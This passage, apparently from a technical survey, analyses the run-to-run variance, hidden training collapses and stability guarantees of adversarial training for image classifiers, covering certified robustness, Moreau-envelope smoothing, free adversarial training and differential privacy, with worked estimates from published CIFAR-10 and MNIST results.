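The benchmark's tables don't list the scores of individual runs, but the mean and standard deviation limit what ELLE's three scores on CIFAR-10 could be. No method in the benchmark averaged more than 50.49% under AutoAttack. If no single ELLE run scored above 51% either, the lowest run must have scored between 3.3% and 3.7%, and the other two between 42.7% and 51%.

This calculation uses the standard deviation formula that divides by one less than the number of runs. With the other common formula, which divides by the number of runs, one ELLE run would have to score above 61%.

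If the two better runs had equal scores, the same calculation gives the following estimates for each attack. CR is another strong attack in the benchmark.

| Attack | Published mean and standard deviation | Each of the two better runs | Remaining run |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 50.74 ± 3.46 | 52.7 | 46.7 |
| PGD-20 | 48.89 ± 5.98 | 52.3 | 42.0 |
| PGD-50 | 47.19 ± 8.82 | 52.3 | 37.0 |
| CR | 39.77 ± 12.77 | 47.1 | 25.0 |
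| AutoAttack | 32.46 ± 25.27 | 47.1 | 3.3 |

The two better runs score 47.1% under both CR and AutoAttack, and these attacks also give similar results for every other method on CIFAR-10. The remaining run looks fairly robust under PGD-10 but has almost no robustness under AutoAttack.

ELLE's three runs therefore probably scored about 47%, 47% and 3%, all far from the published mean of 32%. One standard deviation either side of that mean spans 7% to 58%, which excludes the collapsed run and includes scores that no method in the benchmark reached.

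An average also combines how often a method works with how well it works. A method that scores 47% in nine runs out of ten and 3% in the tenth has the same mean, 42.6%, as a method that always scores 42.6%. A user of the first method could test each model, discard the collapsed ones and train again, which would take about 1.1 runs per good model. This works only if the test is strong enough to detect a collapse, and PGD-10 would probably have missed the one in ELLE's collapsed run.

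Researchers can avoid these problems by publishing each run's score, the share of runs that collapsed and the worst score. Listing three scores takes hardly more space than giving a mean and a standard deviation. The worst score is hard to interpret without the number of runs, because more runs give more chances of a collapse. If 10% of runs collapse, the chance of seeing at least one collapse is 27% in three runs and 88% in 20.

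### Failures that the best checkpoint hides

A small standard deviation does not mean that training is stable. Plain FGSM has a standard deviation of only 0.30 points on CIFAR-10, but when Pan retrained it under the benchmark's protocol, all three runs collapsed around epoch 20 of 100.

Such collapses don't show in the benchmark's results because it keeps the model from the epoch with the best PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images. It also averages the weights, and averaged weights can stay robust after the current ones have collapsed. Either could explain how plain FGSM still reaches 37.28%. Since the runs fail at about the same time, the saved models are similar and the standard deviation is small. The lost training still lowers their accuracy on unaltered images to 69.17%, compared with 78.59% for N-FGSM.

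This may also explain why FGSM with random starts varies so much between runs. Its three saved models had a mean score of 43.09% and a standard deviation of 5.33 points, so none can have scored below about 36.9%, and none had fully collapsed. Two runs could have scored 46.2% and the third 36.9%. The third would then have scored 43.3% under PGD-10 and 72.3% on unaltered images, close to plain FGSM's 43.0% and 69.2%. That run could have collapsed early, with its model saved just before the collapse. This is only a plausible guess, because evenly spaced scores of 37.8%, 43.1% and 48.4% would also fit the published figures.

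Choosing the best checkpoint also hides slow declines. In the main results of Wu and colleagues, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.81% at the best epoch to 43.19% at the last for plain PGD training, and from 50.38% to 47.18% with ADR. ADR's advantage is 1.6 percentage points at the best checkpoints and 4.0 at the final ones. Testing the best checkpoint is right if people will use that model, but a study of stability also needs the final score and the epoch of the best checkpoint.

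### How many runs are enough

Suppose each run collapses with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* runs all avoid collapse is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. For four runs,

$$(1-p)^4=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/4}\approx0.53$$

None of the four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed in the experiments on resetting the weights. However, four successful runs are consistent with a collapse rate as high as 53%, which Pan acknowledges as a limitation.

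Two of the four runs without resets collapsed, but that comparison is weak too. If two of the eight runs were going to collapse with or without resets, both would be in the group without resets 21% of the time. The experiment that reset a single run at different epochs is better evidence that resets work.

Showing that the collapse rate is below 10% takes 29 runs without a collapse, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299. At about 2,000 seconds per run, the typical time for FGSM on CIFAR-10 in the benchmark, 29 runs take about 16 hours and 299 take about a week. Showing that collapses are rare is therefore practical for small networks, but the computing time grows quickly for large ones.

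If no runs collapse, the mean is more useful, and its standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) calculates how many runs are needed for models that classify noisy copies of each image. With a standard deviation of 0.4 points between training runs, it takes 16 runs to estimate the mean accuracy with a standard error of 0.1 points. With a higher noise level, it would take roughly 400.

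Three runs are too few to rank methods that score nearly the same. NuAT's mean on CIFAR-10 is 0.11 points above that of LIET, another single-step method, but the standard error of this difference is about 0.14 points.

### Certified robustness

An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A lower bound comes from certified robustness, which is the share of inputs for which a program called a verifier proves that no change within the budget alters the model's prediction. An input counts as robust under the attack but not as certified if the attack finds no change within the budget that alters the prediction and the verifier finds no proof that none exists.

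Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks with different seeds on MNIST's handwritten digits. They stopped each run when test accuracy reached 99.4%, then gave a verifier up to five minutes for each of 100 test images. They repeated the experiment on photographs of the surface of Mars, with frost detection as the task.

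| Images | Budget | Mean certified (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3 | 6.0 |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1 | 5.9 |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 |

The largest standard deviation is 28.9 points (the paper also gives 28.8), while the same networks' accuracy on unaltered digits had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points. The share of images certified differed by 83 points between the highest and lowest networks.

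One reason for such a large spread is that the networks had only ordinary training, which did not control how large a change each image could withstand. Suppose these limits follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.007 and a standard deviation of 0.001. At a budget of 0.007, half the images are robust. If another seed raises every image's limit by 0.0007, about 76% are robust, and if it lowers every limit by that much, about 24% are. A modest shift therefore has a large effect when the budget is close to most images' limits. Attack-based accuracy would vary for the same reason.

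The verifier can add variation that an attack would not. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. If the allowed changes can push a unit's input across zero, the verifier may have to check both cases, and 20 such units can produce about a million combinations. Two equally robust networks can have very different numbers of these units, so the verifier may finish in time for one and not the other. Running AutoAttack on Le and Cao's ten networks would help show how much of the spread comes from failed proofs.

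Training for certification seems to reduce the spread considerably. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) used interval bound propagation, which computes the range of values each part of the network could take under attack and trains the network to predict correctly over that range. Over ten seeds with a budget of 0.3, the standard deviation of certified robustness on MNIST was 2.45 points for a fully connected network and 0.56 for a convolutional one. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the figures were 1.82 and 0.86.

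The paper's main results for the two MNIST networks came from the best of the ten seeds, because the hyperparameters were tuned on that seed. For the fully connected network, the reported result was 74.0%, while the average across seeds was 70.7%.

Le and Cao argue that their results cast doubt on 11 papers that claimed improvements in certified robustness of 2 to 10 points without giving confidence intervals. The smaller improvements may well need more runs to confirm. But the noise in networks with ordinary training is a poor guide to the noise in methods designed for certification, and an improvement of 10 points would be about four times a standard deviation of 2.45.

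They also suggest that more test data is unlikely to reduce the variation. That is probably right for MNIST, where networks with many certified images in one half of the test set also had many in the other half, with correlations of at least 96.6%. It is less convincing for the Mars photographs, because with only 100 images, independent errors alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 5 points, close to the measured value at most budgets.

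## Training algorithms designed to be stable

Kinks in the worst-case loss add a term to the stability bounds that doesn't shrink with more data, and some researchers have changed the training algorithm to remove this term. Their proofs limit how much one training example can affect the trained model. This doesn't guarantee that the model is robust, since even a useless method that ignores its data is perfectly stable.

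### Adding noise to avoid the kinks

Xing and colleagues add random noise to both the weights and the inputs. Each update has four steps:

1. Add bell-shaped noise to every weight, giving temporary weights $\tilde\theta_t$, and to every input value, giving $\tilde x$.
2. Attack $\tilde x$ using the temporary weights.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the temporary weights.
4. Apply that gradient to the original weights, and pull them back if their length exceeds a limit *r*.

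With π for the attack and $\Pi_r$ for the last correction, the rule is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\Pi_r\big(\theta_t-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta L(\tilde\theta_t,\;\pi(\tilde x;\,y,\tilde\theta_t),\;y)\big)$$

The model with one weight shows why this helps. Its worst-case loss has a kink at *w* = 1, and two runs at 0.999 and 1.001 ended up 0.038 apart after one step with a learning rate of 0.1. If both runs add the same noise to the weight, with a standard deviation of 0.05, they land on opposite sides of the kink only when the noise is between −0.001 and 0.001, which happens about 1.6% of the time. Otherwise they face the same attack and move slightly closer. The expected distance after the step is about 0.0022.

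Let *P* be the probability that an update lands near a kink despite the noise. For an exact attack and a constant learning rate, the expected distance between twin runs is at most of order

$$\Big(\sqrt P+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big)\alpha\sqrt T+\Big(P+\frac1n\Big)\alpha T$$

Without noise, the first bracket is of order 1. In the running example (α = 0.01, *n* = 50,000 and *T* = 1,000,000), that gives a distance of about 10, ignoring constants. With noise and *P* = 0.0001, the distance is about 1.3. With *P* = 0.001, it is above 10 again, so noise improves the bound only if it keeps more than 999 of every 1,000 updates away from the kinks. Counting a narrower region as "near a kink" lowers *P*, but the proof then requires a smaller learning rate.

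The proof covers linear regression, logistic regression and a linear classifier with a smoothed hinge loss. It assumes that the inputs follow a bell-shaped distribution and that the length of the adversarial change to each input is limited. If the limit instead applies to each input value separately, the loss has kinks in many more places and the bound is worse. Xing and colleagues also prove a version for very wide networks with one hidden layer.

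They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, counting random crops and flips as noise in the images. The table shows average accuracy under attack over five runs, in per cent.

| Training | Training images | Test images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crops, flips or noise | 75.5 | 37.1 | 38.5 |
| Crops and flips | 50.5 | 36.2 | 14.3 |
| Crops, flips and weight noise | 47.9 | 37.6 | 10.3 |

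Crops and flips removed most of the gap but slightly lowered test accuracy. They differ from the noise in the proof, since shifting a whole image mainly gives the network more varied examples. Weight noise narrowed the gap by another four points and raised test accuracy by 1.5 points. The gain was larger for TRADES with a limit on the perturbation's length, where test accuracy rose from 57.0% to 61.5%. The noise adds almost no computation, because each update needs the same number of gradients.

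### A smooth substitute for the loss

Another approach keeps the kinks in the loss but takes some of the steps on a smooth function built from it. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, use the Moreau envelope,

$$M(u)=\min_w\Big[h(w)+\frac p2\,\|w-u\|^2\Big]$$

where *h* is the average worst-case loss on the training set, *u* is a second set of weights, and *p* sets how strongly *w* is tied to *u*.

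For *h*(*w*) = |*w*| and *p* = 1, the best *w* is zero whenever *u* lies between −1 and 1. For larger *u* it is *u* − 1, and for smaller *u* it is *u* + 1. Substituting these values gives

$$M(u)=\begin{cases}u^2/2 & \text{if } |u|\le1\\ |u|-1/2 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The envelope rounds the sharp bottom of |*w*| and keeps the minimum at zero. If two runs start at 0.001 and −0.001 and each takes one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.01, the distance between them grows from 0.002 to 0.018 on |*w*| but shrinks to 0.00198 on the envelope.

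The algorithm alternates between two minimizations:

1. Inner: hold *u* fixed and run adversarial training on *w*, with the penalty $\frac p2\|w-u\|^2$ added to the loss.
2. Outer: move *u* towards the result, $u\leftarrow\tau u+(1-\tau)w$, with τ = 1 − α*p*.

When *w* is the exact inner minimum, the gradient of the envelope *M* at *u* is *p*(*u* − *w*), so the outer step is gradient descent on *M*. The final model uses *u*.

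Suppose *h* is convex. Replacing one training example changes the slope of the average loss by at most 2*L*/*n*. The penalty makes the inner problem curve upwards at a rate of at least *p*, so its minimum moves by at most 2*L*/(*pn*), and the slope of the envelope changes by at most 2*L*/*n*. The envelope is smooth and convex, so nothing else pushes the twin runs apart. If the inner run stops within a distance ζ of its minimum, then

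$$\text{gap}\le L\Big(\frac{2L}{n}+2p\zeta\Big)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t$$

where *T* counts outer steps. The jump size η no longer appears, but the inner error ζ does.

In the experiments, $\alpha_t$ was 1/(*pt*). With *L* = *p* = 1 and 200 outer steps, the bound is about 0.0002 if every inner minimum is exact. A standard result for SGD guarantees an error ζ of at most (*L* + *pD*)/(*p*√*N*) after *N* inner steps, where *D* is the largest distance between allowed weights. With one epoch per outer step and *D* = 100, this error can be up to 0.45, which raises the bound to about 5.

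Making the error small enough takes about *n*² inner steps, or 50,000 epochs on CIFAR-10. Xiao and colleagues say that their method needs no extra computation, since plain SGD also needs about *n*² steps to be stable on a loss with kinks. In practice, they propose one epoch per outer step. This takes about as much computation as ordinary training, plus memory for a second copy of the weights, but gives up most of the guarantee.

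### What weak convexity requires

For networks, the proof replaces convexity with weak convexity. A function *h* is weakly convex if, for some number *l*, adding $\frac l2\|w\|^2$ makes it convex. Such a function can curve downwards, but never at a rate above *l*. It can have V-shaped kinks, as |*w*| does, but not upside-down ones, as −|*w*| does.

The maximum of several smooth functions has only V-shaped kinks, so an attack on a smooth loss produces a weakly convex worst-case loss. Networks with ReLU units can have both V-shaped and upside-down V-shaped kinks even without an attack, so their losses aren't generally weakly convex. The inner problem also needs *p* to be larger than *l*, and nobody knows *l* for a real network. If both conditions hold, the inner runs are accurate enough and the outer learning rate shrinks like 1/*t*, then the gap is at most of order $T^q/n$ for some *q* below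 1.

### Less robust overfitting, but probably because of averaging

Xiao and colleagues trained networks for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and first cut the learning rate after epoch 100. Robust test accuracy began to fall around then with SGD, but not with the envelope method. For a 28-layer network on CIFAR-10, the envelope method raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.91% to 55.23% with TRADES and from 50.80% to 51.66% with the plain worst-case loss.

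These gains probably come from averaging the weights. With *p* = 0, the penalty disappears and the method becomes ordinary weight averaging, for which the proof gives no bound. In a separate comparison with TRADES, robust accuracy was 63.17% at *p* = 0 and averaged 63.10% across eleven positive values of *p* from 0.00001 to 100,000. Setting τ to zero, which removes the averaging, lowered robust accuracy to 56.86%.

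The comparison may not have tested strong penalties. At a learning rate of 0.1, plain gradient descent diverges on this penalty once *p* exceeds 20. Training still worked with *p* at 100,000, so the code probably scaled the penalty down.

The averaging schedule could also explain why robust accuracy didn't fall. With τ = (*t* − 1)/*t*, *u* is the plain average of the weights from the end of every epoch. At epoch 200, half of the weights in that average still come from before the first cut in the learning rate. The exponential average that Rebuffi's group used had lost almost all of its pre-cut weights within 30 epochs of the cut, and its robustness declined. A longer run could show whether the envelope method prevents the decline or only delays it.

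### Updating both players at once

Ordinary adversarial training attacks each image almost to the maximum before changing the weights. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *Train simultaneously, generalize better*, studied what happens if both players take one gradient step at a time:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\alpha_t\nabla_wf(w_t,v_t),\qquad v_{t+1}=v_t+a_t\nabla_vf(w_t,v_t)$$

Here *w* minimizes *f*, *v* maximizes it, and $\alpha_t$ and $a_t$ are their learning rates. A full maximization can make *v* jump after a tiny change in *w*, while a gradient step moves *v* only a short distance.

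Their main comparison assumes that *f* is smooth with constant β and curves downwards in *v* at a rate of at least μ. Let κ be β/μ, and let both learning rates be *c*/*t*. The bounds on the gap are then of order $T^q/n$, with

$$q_{\text{simultaneous}}=\frac{2c\beta}{2c\beta+1},\qquad q_{\text{full}}=\frac{(\kappa/2+1)c\beta}{(\kappa/2+1)c\beta+1}$$

With κ = 20, *c*β = 0.1 and a million steps, $T^q$ is 10 for simultaneous updates and about 1,400 for full maximization. Farnia and Ozdaglar also prove a bound for simultaneous updates without the downward curvature, but they have none for full maximization in that case.

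Simultaneous updates can also spiral outwards, as in the game with payoff *xy*. When the payoff is *w*·(*z* − *v*), where *z* is a data point, this spiralling can make the gap grow exponentially. In Farnia and Ozdaglar's simulation with 50 features and 1,000 examples, the gap grew for about 15,000 steps, until the players reached their limits, and then oscillated with an amplitude of about 6.2. The gap stayed below 0.5 with the proximal point method, which solves a small game around the current point at each step.

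They also trained GANs for 100,000 steps. A large gap appeared after about 30,000 steps when they took 100 maximization steps per minimization step, but not when they took one of each. But the 100-step runs also used a learning rate five times as high for the maximizing player, so the number of steps may not be the only cause. Xing and colleagues object that GANs and adversarial training are different problems. In a GAN, the maximizing player is a single network that persists throughout training, while adversarial training has a separate perturbation for every image.

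### Free adversarial training

Cheng, Fu and Farnia (2024), in *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training*, apply the idea to classifiers. Free adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2019 to save time, works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of images and a random perturbation for each.
2. In one backward pass, compute the gradients of the loss with respect to both the weights and the perturbations.
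3. Use them to update the weights and the perturbations together, keeping the perturbations within the budget.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the batch has had *m* updates, then draw a new batch.

Each weight update needs one gradient computation, compared with 11 for ten-step PGD.

Cheng and colleagues prove bounds on the generalization gap of order $(T/n)^q$ for ordinary adversarial training and $T^{q'}/n$ for free training, with both exponents below 1. If both exponents are 1/2, the bounds for a million steps ($T$) on 50,000 images ($n$) are about 4.5 and 0.02. The proof assumes a loss between 0 and 1, so the gap can't exceed 1 and a bound of 4.5 gives no information. Comparing two upper bounds also doesn't prove that one method has a smaller gap.

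The proof for free training requires a smooth loss, a limit on the perturbation's length, a learning rate that shrinks like 1/*t* and image gradients that never fall below a fixed length. The last condition is the most doubtful, because images that the model fits well have very small gradients. Such images are one of the two sources of kinks that Xing and colleagues identified, so the condition excludes part of the problem.

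Cheng and colleagues prove a similar bound for single-step training, which is known for collapsing. The bound is compatible with collapse because a collapsed model fails under strong attacks on both training and test images, so the gap between its training and test performance is small.

They also trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with a budget of 8/255. The table shows accuracy under PGD, in per cent.

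| Training | Training images | Test images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-step PGD | 95.1 | 43.7 | 51.4 |
| Single-step | 81.4 | 38.9 | 42.5 |
| Free, *m* = 2 | 37.9 | 28.2 | 9.7 |
| Free, *m* = 4 | 63.7 | 46.3 | 17.4 |
| Free, *m* = 8 | 55.6 | 48.2 | 7.4 |
| Free, *m* = 10 | 52.7 | 46.9 | 5.8 |

Free training with *m* = 2 has a much smaller gap between training and test accuracy than PGD training, but is 15.5 points less accurate on test images. With *m* = 8, free training beats PGD training on test images, but lower accuracy on training images accounts for 39.5 of the 44 points by which the gap shrinks. The PGD model was also heavily overfitted. In experiments by Rice and colleagues, early stopping alone gave an 18-layer network a robust accuracy of about 53%. The setups differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that free training may not beat PGD training stopped at the right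 time.

Other tests suggest that free training really did improve on the overfitted model. It was more robust to Square Attack and to attacks designed for a different network. Its gap also shrank faster when Cheng and colleagues increased the training set from 10,000 to 50,000 images while keeping the number of steps fixed.

### Stability through privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a finished model can reveal about any one training example. A training algorithm *A* has this property at level (ω, ν) if, for any datasets *S* and *S′* that differ in one example and any set *B* of possible models,

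$$\Pr[A(S)\in B]\le e^{\omega}\,\Pr[A(S')\in B]+\nu$$

He, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness, Privacy, and Generalization of Adversarial Training*, prove that this implies uniform stability of at most

$$M(1-e^{-\omega})+M\nu e^{-\omega}$$

where *M* is the largest possible loss. When ν is zero, the argument is short. Every outcome is at least $e^{-\omega}$ times as likely under *S′* as under *S*, so the expected loss can fall by at most a fraction $1-e^{-\omega}$. The loss doesn't need to be smooth or convex. With ω = 0.1 the bound is about 0.1*M*, and with ω = 1 it is 0.63*M*.

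He and colleagues assume that the random choice of batches already acts like noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails, so they don't add noise to make training private. Under this assumption, ω grows in proportion to the largest gradients, which are usually larger in adversarial training than in ordinary training.

This is a weak basis for a privacy guarantee because a dataset has only finitely many possible batches, so replacing one image can produce updates that were impossible before. Differential privacy allows such updates with probability at most ν.

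In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, training with larger budgets gave higher robust accuracy but also larger generalization gaps, and attackers could more often tell whether an image had been in the training set. These two problems are related, because such attacks exploit differences in how a model responds to training images and new ones.

Adding real noise would give a valid guarantee but reduce accuracy. Suppose training adds Laplace noise to the full gradient in each of 76,600 steps, with a target of ω = 1 and ν = 0.00001, and the absolute values in each example's gradient add up to at most 1. He and colleagues' formula then requires noise with a scale of about 0.05 on each weight. In a network with 11 million weights, the noise has a length of about 250, while the gradient's length is at most 1. Better methods need less noise, but any added noise makes the gradient harder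 to follow.

### Comparing the designs

The table gives the bounds without constants. The bound for noise injection limits the distance between twin runs, and the other bounds limit the gap. The exponent *q* is below 1 but differs between methods.

| Design | Main conditions | Bound | Gap (points) | Robust test accuracy | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise injection | Linear model, updates rarely near kinks | $(\sqrt P+1/\sqrt n)\,\alpha\sqrt T+(P+1/n)\,\alpha T$ | 14.3 to 10.3 | 36.2% to 37.6% | Almost none |
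| Moreau envelope | Weakly convex loss, accurate inner minimum | $T^q/n$ | – | 51.9% to 55.2% (TRADES, AutoAttack) | Second copy of the weights |
| Free training, *m* = 8 | Smooth loss, no tiny image gradients | $T^q/n$ | 51.4 to 7.4 | 43.7% to 48.2% | None, and faster than PGD |
| Privacy noise | Bounded loss, enough noise in every update | $M(1-e^{-\omega})+M\nu e^{-\omega}$ | – | – | Noisier gradients |

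The accuracies aren't comparable between rows, because the networks, baselines and attacks differ. The gap is only an indirect measure of stability. A direct comparison would measure how much the loss on attacked images differs between twin runs of each design. It should use models with equal robust accuracy under AutoAttack, since a design can otherwise look stable merely because its models have learned less.
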